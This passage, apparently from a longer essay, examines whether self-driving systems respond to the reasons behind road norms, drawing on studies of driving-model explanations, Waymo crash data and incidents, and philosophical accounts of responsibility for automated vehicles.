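If a written reason guides a car, changing the reason should change the path. Manalu and colleagues found only a modest effect of this kind in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found that such effects can build up. They ran the same model on an empty simulated road and kept replacing its explanation with one that called for braking because of a car. A single replacement shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by about 0.4 metres. After 5.9 seconds of repeated replacements, the car was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. An explanation that called for acceleration lengthened the planned distance, but by less.

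The researchers also removed the model's own explanation and put it back unchanged. The plan stayed the same, so the braking came from the new text rather than the procedure. They warn that the effects would probably be smaller on real roads, because Alpamayo had not trained on images from this simulator and may have relied less on its cameras.

Their results for ORION show why agreement between a model's words and its driving is not enough to establish that it responds to reasons. ORION's stated intention matched its action in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene, which was better overall than Alpamayo. The researchers took an explanation that had made ORION brake and inserted it at other moments. On average, this shortened the planned distance by 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened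 it by 0.85 metres.

ORION's explanation thus affects the car, but the meaning of the explanation contributes little or nothing to that effect. As in Davidson's example of the climber, something that would make sense of the action causes it in the wrong way.

### Changing the road

A model might also respond to a reason without writing it down, so testers need to change the scene as well as the text. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from Alpamayo-1.5's internal representation of its camera images, but 58 per cent of the model's planned paths ran into the obstacle.

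The model contained information about the obstacle but made little use of it. The distance it planned to travel depended mainly on its past speed. On recorded drives, removing its record of past motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Replacing the explanation with one from another scene had an even smaller effect than blanking the cameras.

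In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 metres ahead. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres. Most plans at that range already involved braking nearly to a halt, though too late, so there was limited room for improvement. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, and the researchers treat this result only as supporting evidence.

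The model was able to brake in time. When the researchers gave it the obstacle's exact position as it generated a path, without retraining it, the share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5 per cent. They also ran simulations in which the vehicle ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model hit that vehicle in 13 of 24 scenes without the correction and in none with it. These figures do not show how often such a model would crash on real roads, because the researchers built situations that are rare in recorded driving.

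Manalu and colleagues erased objects from real camera images, choosing those that the model's own explanation had given as relevant, such as a stopped truck. The new explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, so the text depended on the images. But the model's path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 explained that it was nudging right for a truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it was nudging left for another vehicle, but its path hardly changed. The study does not report how often this happened.

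A reason can also be present in a scene without applying yet. Chembu and colleagues give the example of a green light, a pedestrian beside the crosswalk and a parked car. The green light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it if they stepped out, and the parked car is irrelevant. On questions about such differences, the best of 13 models scored 70.6 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for guessing. All the models were weakest at explaining what conditions would change the situation. Models that answered better did not predict the human driver's path noticeably better, but a study of only 13 models could have missed a moderate relationship.

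### Reading other people's intentions

Obstacles and parked cars have no intentions, so tests that use only them leave out much of what drivers respond to. *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026) tests six language models on encounters with other road users, described in text rather than shown in images. In one encounter, two cars reach an unmarked junction at the same time. The simulator sets in advance whether the other car will yield or push through, but gives the model only that car's position, speed and recent movement. The model must choose an action every half second, and the other car reacts. In the other two encounters, a pedestrian may be crossing or only pretending to, and a driver may or may not make room for a merge.

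The score depends on whether the car gets through without a collision, not on what the model writes. Kumar removed an earlier bonus for reasoning because models could earn it by using words such as "safe" and "yield". A model also cannot do well by always going or always stopping, since the right action depends on the other person's intention. The best model succeeded in 68 per cent of encounters on average. In the merge, the models all did about equally well, and going ahead was often enough.

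In harder versions, the other car bluffs by braking gently as if to yield, then driving on as soon as the model starts to go. A careful driver would creep forward and wait until the other car had stopped. Kumar found that bluffs caused problems for even strong models, but random errors in the reported speeds did not, because the models could average them out over several turns.

The unmarked junction is a good test of whether a model uses another driver's intention, but it does not test whether the model represents who ought to go first. No sign or line gives either car priority, and the correct move is whatever fits the other driver's plan, so a model could get a perfect score by always giving way to aggressive drivers.

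Models have further problems with images. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports pilot tests in which vision-language models interpreted the gestures of people directing traffic. Without special training, the models were not reliable enough for safety-critical decisions, which matters for cases like the officer at the crash scene. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models predicted crossing less well than a network built for the task, and that prompting them to reason step by step did not help. After additional training, the best of them beat that network by 9 per cent in accuracy. Information about eye gaze also helped, so engineers can reduce some of the weakness by improving training and inputs.

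### A more decisive test

A better experiment could keep the cyclist but use a model that drives in a simulator. The model's decisions would have consequences there, and time would not stop while the model computes. The prompt would contain no list of reasons. The tester would pair each relevant change to the scene with a change that looks similar but should not matter.

| Change to the scene | Expected effect |
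|---|---|
| A dashed line replaces the solid one | Overtakes more readily |
| The solid line is worn but still visible | None |
| A car approaches in the opposite lane | Overtakes less readily |
| The same car approaches on a separate road behind a barrier | None |
| A police officer waves traffic past the cyclist | Overtakes despite the solid line |
| The officer waves to a friend on the pavement | None |

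The result would be the effect of the relevant changes minus the effect of their look-alikes. Experts disagree about whether the car should cross a solid line, but the tester would not need to settle this because the table predicts only the direction of each change. Runs on 200 different roads would be more informative than 200 runs on one road. Human drivers should face the same scenes, since they also miss dashed lines and misread gestures.

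A model that imitates people could still pass by copying how drivers usually react to lines and officers. The tester could invent a norm to find out whether the model can apply one it has not seen anyone follow. For example, the tester might tell the model in its instructions that a blue stripe along the kerb in this town gives cyclists the whole lane until the next junction. The model should then stay behind cyclists on striped roads, overtake as before on other roads, and return to its old behaviour everywhere once it learns the town has repealed the rule.

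If the model writes explanations, the tester should also edit the reason while leaving the stated decision alone. For example, the tester could change the distance of an oncoming car from 60 metres to 300 metres. The camera images must be ambiguous about the distance, so that the model has no good grounds for ignoring the text. Scrambled versions of the same sentence would show whether any change came from its meaning, which apparently was not the case in ORION.

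The last part would test how the model responds to an objection. Suppose the car passes a cyclist who is wobbling in a strong wind, and the tester adds to the model's instructions a complaint that the car left too little room for someone so unsteady. If the model responds to the reason for the complaint, it should leave more room for the next unsteady cyclist, even if the cause is a heavy bag on the handlebars rather than wind, but it should not leave the same extra room for every bicycle chained to a fence.

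## What robotaxi experience shows about missing understanding

If automated vehicles do not understand the norms of the road, their driving may show it, or it may make little practical difference as long as they keep their distance and stop for whatever is in front of them. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far enough without anyone at the wheel for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Regulators have also documented cases in which the cars plainly behaved wrongly, although nobody was hurt.

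### Crashes per million miles

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, published a comparison covering Waymo's driverless cars in four cities between 2021 and 2024. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars travelled about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot gives the human rate as 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower.

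The table adds results for particular cities and crash types. The two rear-end crash figures come from the abstract of *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026).

| Comparison | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
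| Crashes involving no other vehicle | 85% lower |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, and IIHS notes that the sample there was relatively small. A few more or fewer crashes could probably have changed the result, so it is weak evidence either way.

The main difficulty was that companies report more of their crashes than human drivers do. Until 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park, whereas about half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported. The researchers therefore removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, for example, but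 not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Across all companies, 22 per cent of 736 crashes met this standard. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

This method depends on judgement, and the companies wrote the descriptions. But one remaining bias probably works against Waymo, because many people fail to report crashes they should, while the researchers counted every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported.

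The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, but only indirect evidence of how well they fit in with other road users. The most relevant figure is how often they are hit from behind. A car that brakes for no visible reason, or sets off and then hesitates, is easy for the driver behind to hit. If Waymo's cars often did this, other drivers should have hit them from behind more often than they hit each other, but they did so 40 per cent less often. This is further evidence against a literal reading of Collins's claim about traffic.

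A low crash rate can also hide a weakness in dealing with people. IIHS's president, David Harkey, points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. An interview in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) adds that the cars do not get drunk and apparently do not speed. Suppose that of every 100 human crashes, 80 come from inattention, alcohol or speeding, and 20 from misreading other people. A vehicle that avoided the 80 but had 60 per cent more crashes from misreading people would have 32 crashes, also 68 per cent fewer.

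Crash rates leave out encounters in which people get out of the way in time, as the family did when they jumped back onto the pavement. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these technologies by data from millions of miles, not by a single viral video. That is good advice for estimating how often the cars crash, but a single incident can still show how a decision went wrong, especially when a company has to explain it to a regulator.

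### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of such a bus. It stopped at first, then steered round the front of the bus, passing near children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, describes the manoeuvre in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation.

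Waymo explained the underlying fault that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included features to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car yielding to a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

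The cars had therefore detected the buses and begun to respond correctly. A person would have known that the driver of a bus with its stop arm out is waiting for children and wants the car to stay where it is. The software got this intention wrong, or at least misjudged whether some priority vehicle needed the space. It then followed the sensible norm of letting buses through when a more important norm required it to stay stopped.

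Waymo's software update reordered the two norms, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This resembles the rankings in a rulebook and fits Prakken's point that somebody has to specify which rule takes priority. The update also changed other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses.

Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November 2025, and its filing covers 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations connected with the fault, for events between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week that autumn, so there was roughly one citation for every 1.2 million miles. Because most of those miles did not include a stopped school bus, a better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove on. Before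 deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing does not give the comparison.

The violations continued after the update. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reported that the Austin school district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, including one on 1 December. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. The company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

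NHTSA opened another inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

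This history gives some support to those who doubt that machines understand norms. A driver who knows that the reason to stop is that a child may run into the road can apply that reason whatever else is happening. A new ranking corrects one cause of wrong decisions but may leave others. However, the later incidents may have had different causes from the earlier ones, and in at least one of them a person gave the car the wrong information.

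### Asking a person what the scene means

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle without steering it. When the software cannot interpret a scene, the vehicle can send a question to a staff member and use the answer in its own driving decision. This lets a company add human judgement to a system that lacks it, at least for scenes that the software identifies as doubtful.

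The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes one such exchange in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

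The Waymo car sent remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms. Another car followed it.

The prompt contained the right question, because the duty to stay depended on whether the signals were on. The software had apparently detected a possible school bus but could not determine with certainty whether its signals were on. The agent presumably knew what a school bus is for but still gave the wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why or describe any change Waymo made as a result. A human driver whose passenger said "no" would probably have looked at the flashing lights again.

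Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. They almost certainly understood school buses well enough, so understanding a norm does not guarantee obeying it. The Waymo car stopped and sent a query, and until it received the answer, it behaved better than most of the human drivers.

Remote assistance can also become slow when many vehicles need it at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark, and some Waymo cars stopped at intersections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before proceeding. So many requests arrived together that replies were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

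The software thus had the relevant norm and usually followed it. A human driver who has passed three blocks of dark shop windows expects the next traffic light to be out too and doesn't need to ask again at each junction. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This supplies some of the wider context a person would have noticed, but it does not by itself help the cars negotiate who goes next, which at a dark junction depends on watching the other drivers.

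### The gap beside the patrol cars

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol ran a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, holding back vehicles while workers cleared debris. A driverless Waymo car approached the stopped vehicles, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers moved to block it, one of them swerving into the gap, and the car eventually rejoined the waiting traffic. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the police had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

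The video cannot show whether the software identified the vehicles ahead as police cars. The software must have represented the opening as space the car might use, or the car would not have moved towards it. The drivers already waiting could see the same space, but they understood that it was empty because the police were keeping everyone out, much as the gap in the airport café queue was empty because people were standing in line.

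The car may have failed to recognise the patrol cars, or recognised them without connecting them to the empty road. Or it may have treated them as an obstruction, like the delivery van in the rulebook example. Only someone with access to Waymo's records could tell which of these faults occurred.

The day before, three Waymo cars had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) responded to the two incidents by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept running on ordinary streets. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) also reports the company's statement that the California incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

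Closed roads had caused problems before, and federal records list 13 earlier cases in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" signs closing the ramps. Some of the Bay Area cars entered construction lanes because the software gave priority to avoiding other hazards, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Failing to recognise a sign is a perception problem, but the cars that entered construction lanes to avoid other hazards may have recognised the closure and ranked it too low.

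Waymo had paused freeway trips in May 2026 and filed a recall the next month. According to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, it later returned to freeways, starting with Phoenix. The November incidents suggest that the repairs did not cover every kind of closure. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV pointed to a recurring pattern. Both descriptions could be true, since a fault can be rare per mile and still recur whenever a car meets a certain kind of scene. The study by Teoh and colleagues can't be used to settle the matter, because it covers a period before Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025.

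California's DMV requires Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to the state's freeways. These conditions concern behaviour, so a car that stopped whenever patrol cars held back traffic could meet them without representing the stop as an order from someone with authority. Stopping reliably would be a large improvement for the officers on the road.

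### Whether being predictable is enough

Some people would go further and say that automated vehicles don't need understanding. Trams cannot swerve or read a gesture, but pedestrians can plan around them because they know where a tram will go and how slowly it stops. If automated vehicles behave consistently, road users could learn to predict them in the same way. Engineers could help by removing the hesitations that confused people in the video studies.

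In 2018, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids discussed this kind of adaptation in traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars. They expected problems because people and machines drive differently and form expectations about each other in different ways. One remedy is to make automated cars drive more like people, but that could mean copying their speeding and other faults. They therefore also considered making human driving more like automated driving, for example with devices that limit a car's speed. This option becomes more attractive if automated cars crash much less often, as Waymo's do.

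The case for predictability is strong for ordinary following and stopping. Other drivers seem to anticipate Waymo's cars well enough to hit them from behind less often than they hit human-driven cars. Predictability also demands less of engineers than Pesch does, since they can measure whether people predict a vehicle correctly.

People can learn how a vehicle behaves only if its behavior stays the same. A tram behaves much the same for decades, while a software release can change a whole fleet in a few weeks. Someone in Austin who had watched Waymo's cars wait for school buses in the spring of 2025 would have had no warning that some of the cars would drive past them that autumn. A company could announce such changes, but Waymo's engineers did not know about this fault until they investigated. People have also had the least chance to learn what the car will do in unusual scenes.

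A predictable car can also fail to do what people are entitled to expect. If a car drove past every stopped school bus at the same speed, parents could predict its behaviour, and children could learn to wait until it had gone. The parents would still have good reason to object, because the law requires drivers to stop so that a seven-year-old does not have to judge the traffic. Bicchieri's distinction between empirical and normative expectations applies here, because everyone could come to expect the car to pass without accepting that it is allowed to.

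The objection to relying on adaptation is that it shifts work and risk from the company to other people. On Interstate 280, officers already managing a hazard had to improvise a barrier against a car whose operator they had not been in touch with. In Austin, the school district reported the violations and pressed for a suspension, which Waymo refused. Neither the officers nor the children had chosen to use a robotaxi. When other people prevent a collision, its absence still counts in the vehicle's favor in crash statistics.

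Defenders of robotaxis can answer that human drivers impose burdens too. Everyone on the road has to watch for drivers who are drunk or looking at their phones, and some people are killed by them. If robotaxis cause far fewer injuries, occasional delays or awkward encounters may be acceptable. That is a good argument about the total burden, but it does not settle who should bear it. A company that profits from the service can take on more of the work, for example by hiring enough remote staff for a power cut or giving police a quick way to reach its vehicles.

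California has moved some of this work back to the companies. Its new rules set standards for remote operations staff and let officials order automated vehicles to stay out of or leave an area during an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Such an order suits a large fire or a flood, when officials have time to define the area. During a brief traffic break to clear debris, the road might be clear before officials could send the notice.

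## Who is responsible for decisions fixed in advance

When an automated car stops behind a delivery van, what it does next depends on choices that people at a company made months earlier. Suppose the van is standing just beyond a bend, on a road with a solid centre line. The car behind it carries one passenger and has nobody at the wheel. The opposite lane is clear, and most human drivers would have gone round the van within seconds. The car waits because its engineers ranked staying on its own side of the line above making progress. Two minutes later, a motorcyclist comes round the bend, brakes too late, hits the waiting car and breaks her leg.

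The car obeyed the law. The motorcyclist was probably going too fast to stop within the distance she could see, so a court might well put most of the blame on her. But the crash would not have happened if the car had driven on, and someone had decided that it should wait.

If a person had been driving the car, the motorcyclist could have asked why they sat there for two minutes. The driver might say they were afraid of meeting a lorry, or admit they had forgotten about the bend. The engineers had never seen this van or this bend. They made one decision for every blocked lane, and if 3,000 cars each meet one twice a week, a single ranking determines more than 300,000 waits a year. They also had time to simulate the choice and ask a lawyer about it, so people can reasonably expect better reasons from them than from a driver with two seconds to think.

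The software can supply a record of the rule it applied, and some models can write a sentence about it, but the software cannot consider the motorcyclist's complaint, concede that two minutes was too long or accept the blame. Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a person who can.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can be held responsible for what certain machines do. In his account, a person is responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or if reactions such as resentment and praise towards her are appropriate. Holding her responsible is fair only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.

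With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the flow of passengers and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The people running the building did nothing wrong. The manufacturer could not have predicted the wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thinks that society can't do without such machines and will therefore have to deal with harms for which nobody is responsible, because nobody had enough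 control over the machine.

Whether the waiting car falls into this gap depends on how it came to wait. If engineers wrote the ranking, the car does not fall into the gap, since Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct explicit rules. If a network learned to wait from recorded driving, nobody can look up the rule, and the case is closer to the lift. But the lift kept learning after delivery, whereas a company that sends its whole fleet a finished version of the software can first test that version in a thousand simulated streets with a van in the way.

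Matthias anticipates this reply in a note about lifts, where he says that statistics on how well lifts usually perform do not rule out errors and so cannot settle who is responsible. This seems too strict. If tests showed that the car regularly waits for minutes behind vans, the company could foresee that somebody might run into it, even if it could not foresee this motorcyclist. People are commonly blamed for harms they could foresee only in this general way, as when someone leaves a ladder across a dark path.

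A company can also choose to use a system whose behavior it cannot predict. In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe warns that deep learning could become "a form of codified irresponsibility" that lets companies avoid both liability and learning from their mistakes. On this view, a company that chooses a method it cannot explain should be held responsible for that choice.

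### Makers, users and a common fund

Makers are the obvious parties to hold liable, because they design the vehicle and know most about its faults. *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) warns that full liability could stop companies from developing automated vehicles at all. If these vehicles cut deaths by even 5 per cent, they would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. The paper treats this as a strong moral reason to limit what makers have to pay. The limit would not protect a company that knowingly sells a dangerous design because fixing it costs too much, as Ford did with the Pinto.

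The philosopher Patrick Lin had raised a difficulty for this argument. Automated cars might save 20,000 people a year but kill 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived, and it is troubling to trade one group's lives for another's. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that the decision should be judged by each person's risk at the time it is made. A seat belt occasionally traps somebody in a burning car, but wearing it was still in that person's interest when they put it on. They add that this reply fails if the vehicles raise the risk for an identifiable group.

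Motorcyclists on winding roads could fare worse if automated cars often stop beyond bends. Other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars less often than they rear-end one another. This is evidence against the worry, at least in cities, but some groups can fare worse even when the average improves.

Another option is to make users watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept this only while users have a real chance of preventing crashes. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. For someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year, that is one in 97 years, and few people could stay alert for something that rare. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a kind of defamation if the state blames a user who never had a real chance to act.

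They prefer to treat all users as imposing a similar small risk on others, and to have users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage. They reject making each user pay for their own car's crashes, because a user whose car crashes did nothing different from the rest and was merely unlucky.

The passenger behind the van would therefore owe no more than anyone else who uses such cars. The motorcyclist could receive compensation from the fund, perhaps reduced because of her own speed, but nobody would have to tell her why the car waited. The legal scholar John Danaher describes a related "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm done by a robot but find no suitable person. A fund does little to close this gap, though perhaps society should sometimes leave the wish to punish unsatisfied.

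### A vehicle under supervision

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks that talk of responsibility gaps exaggerates how independently these vehicles act. He compares two crashes from 2016. Google accepted some responsibility after the collision with the bus in Mountain View. In May of that year, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a Florida highway, and the car's driver, Joshua Brown, died in the collision. Tesla responded that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

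Nyholm grants that an automated car is a fairly advanced agent. It pursues goals, follows rules while doing so, and defers to people who can stop it or change its software. But it lacks what he calls responsible agency, because it cannot discuss the reasons for and against its actions, or defend or change its conduct in response to criticism. He compares it to a child whom an adult has recruited to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible.

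Being unable to predict a machine does not excuse its user either. If someone knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a random process, Nyholm thinks we can sensibly hold that person responsible for any harm it causes. He suggests several questions for working out who is responsible. The table applies them to the car behind the van and to a similar car with its private owner inside.

| Question | Robotaxi | Privately owned car |
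|---|---|---|
| Who supervises it? | The operating company | The owner on the road, the maker through updates |
| Who can take over or stop it? | Mainly the company; the passenger can perhaps end the ride | The owner |
| Whose preferences about driving style does it follow? | The company's | Mostly the maker's |
| Who is better placed to observe it? | The passenger sees the van; the company has the records | The owner |
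| Who understands broadly how it works? | The company | The maker, and the owner to some extent |

For the robotaxi, nearly every answer is that the company is responsible. The answers for the private car are split, and Nyholm leaves open how to divide responsibility in that case. The owner chose the destination, but the maker decided how the car would get there. The owner could have taken the wheel and driven round the van, but may have bought the car to avoid such decisions.

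*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* (2019), a reply to Nyholm, builds on this weakness. It accepts that automated cars don't act independently of people, but argues that worries about gaps are still justified because it is often unclear how to divide responsibility among the people identified. The same difficulty can occur within a company. If one employee set the ranking, a second approved the release and a third decided not to test it beyond bends, each may reasonably think that the others mattered more. But uncertainty about each person's share does not show that nobody was responsible, and courts already deal with such uncertainty when several firms contribute to one accident.

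### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) ask what must be true for people to stay in control of a machine that acts without them. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a soldier might do no more than press a button when a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which says that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They treat the machine as part of that process and arrive at two conditions for meaningful human control.

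The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so in a range of circumstances. In one example, a program sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. CARE-Drive, the experiment with the cyclist and the prompt full of reasons, was an attempt to measure something close to tracking.

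Testing whether the waiting car meets this condition would require varying the scene. The rule against crossing a solid line exists largely to prevent head-on collisions. A car responds to that purpose if it waits while a lorry is coming but crosses the line when the road is clear and traffic is approaching fast from behind, whereas it responds only to the line if it waits in both cases.

One could still argue that a car that refuses to cross the line meets the tracking condition, because the people whose reasons it tracks can be legislators, and legislators forbade crossing the line. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should always obey the traffic rules and sometimes follow unwritten conventions as well. They acknowledge that people who accept the condition can disagree about whose reasons are relevant. Such disagreement does occur, since several of the experts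 interviewed in Delft would have crossed the line to pass a cyclist.

The kind of reason the car tracks also matters. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that the system has to track normative reasons, meaning considerations that really count for or against an action, and that tracking the wrong kind is morally problematic. If the company made its cars wait mainly to avoid fines, the cars would be responding faithfully to what the company wants, but that would not by itself justify leaving a car waiting beyond a bend.

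The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately blame them for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we trace the crash back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Tracing is therefore well suited to decisions that somebody fixed in advance.

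The company could fail if no single person both knows how the car behaves and accepts responsibility for it. Suppose the planning engineers know that the car will wait for minutes, but believe that the safety team is responsible for the consequences. The safety team accepts that responsibility, but believes that the car waits only a few seconds. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap.

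This kind of gap has little to do with machine learning. It can arise even with a ranking that anyone could read, and the company can close it by training its staff and naming one person who must understand and approve the behaviour. That makes it a more useful idea than Matthias's gap, at least for vehicles whose makers test each release.

### Cars that switch between drivers

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) argues that having a person at the wheel may not make control easier. It studies cars that switch between human and automated driving, such as the Tesla in the Florida crash. Its driver, Joshua Brown, was in control in a narrow sense, because the car would have slowed down if he had braked. But the car did not respond to his more general reason, which was to arrive safely. When he ignored its warnings to take the wheel, it could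 have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane, but its designers had not made it do so.

The authors arrange reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the vehicle does. At the near end are intentions to brake or steer. Further away are plans such as getting home safely, and furthest of all are the norms and values of a society. They illustrate the scale with a simple pair of rules:

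1. Respond to a nearer reason only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Among the reasons that remain, respond to the nearest.

In one hypothetical case, Lucy is driving home in thick fog when her car swerves round a wreck she hasn't seen. Her intention to keep going straight conflicted with her plan to get home safely, so the car followed the plan. In another, John wants to drive past the same wreck because he is tired, but his car locks him out of the controls and pulls over because the law obliges him to help. Taking the controls away from the driver can therefore increase human control, if human control means that the car responds to what people have good reason to want.

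Suppose the car behind the van has a driver, who gets impatient, takes the wheel and starts to cross the line. His intention conflicts with a traffic rule, so the car stops him. But waiting beyond the bend conflicts with the safety of the people coming up behind, a reason at least as distant as the traffic rule. The two rules then permit neither crossing nor waiting, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the law or safety takes priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that different algorithms would implement different policies, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a vehicle should track. Their scale helps designers see which reasons conflict, but designers or lawmakers still have to choose between them.

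### Britain's authorised companies

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally without a person watching the road. Each authorised vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that this entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. An earlier law from 2018 requires insurers to compensate the victims of accidents.

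A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in an automated vehicle and could take the controls, but has left the driving to an authorised feature. With some exceptions, UK Parliament made this person immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so being drunk could still be an offence. It can extend to an offence committed after the person takes back control, unless their driving fell below what could be expected of what Parliament calls a "careful and competent driver". This largely settles the worry about blaming people who had no chance to act.

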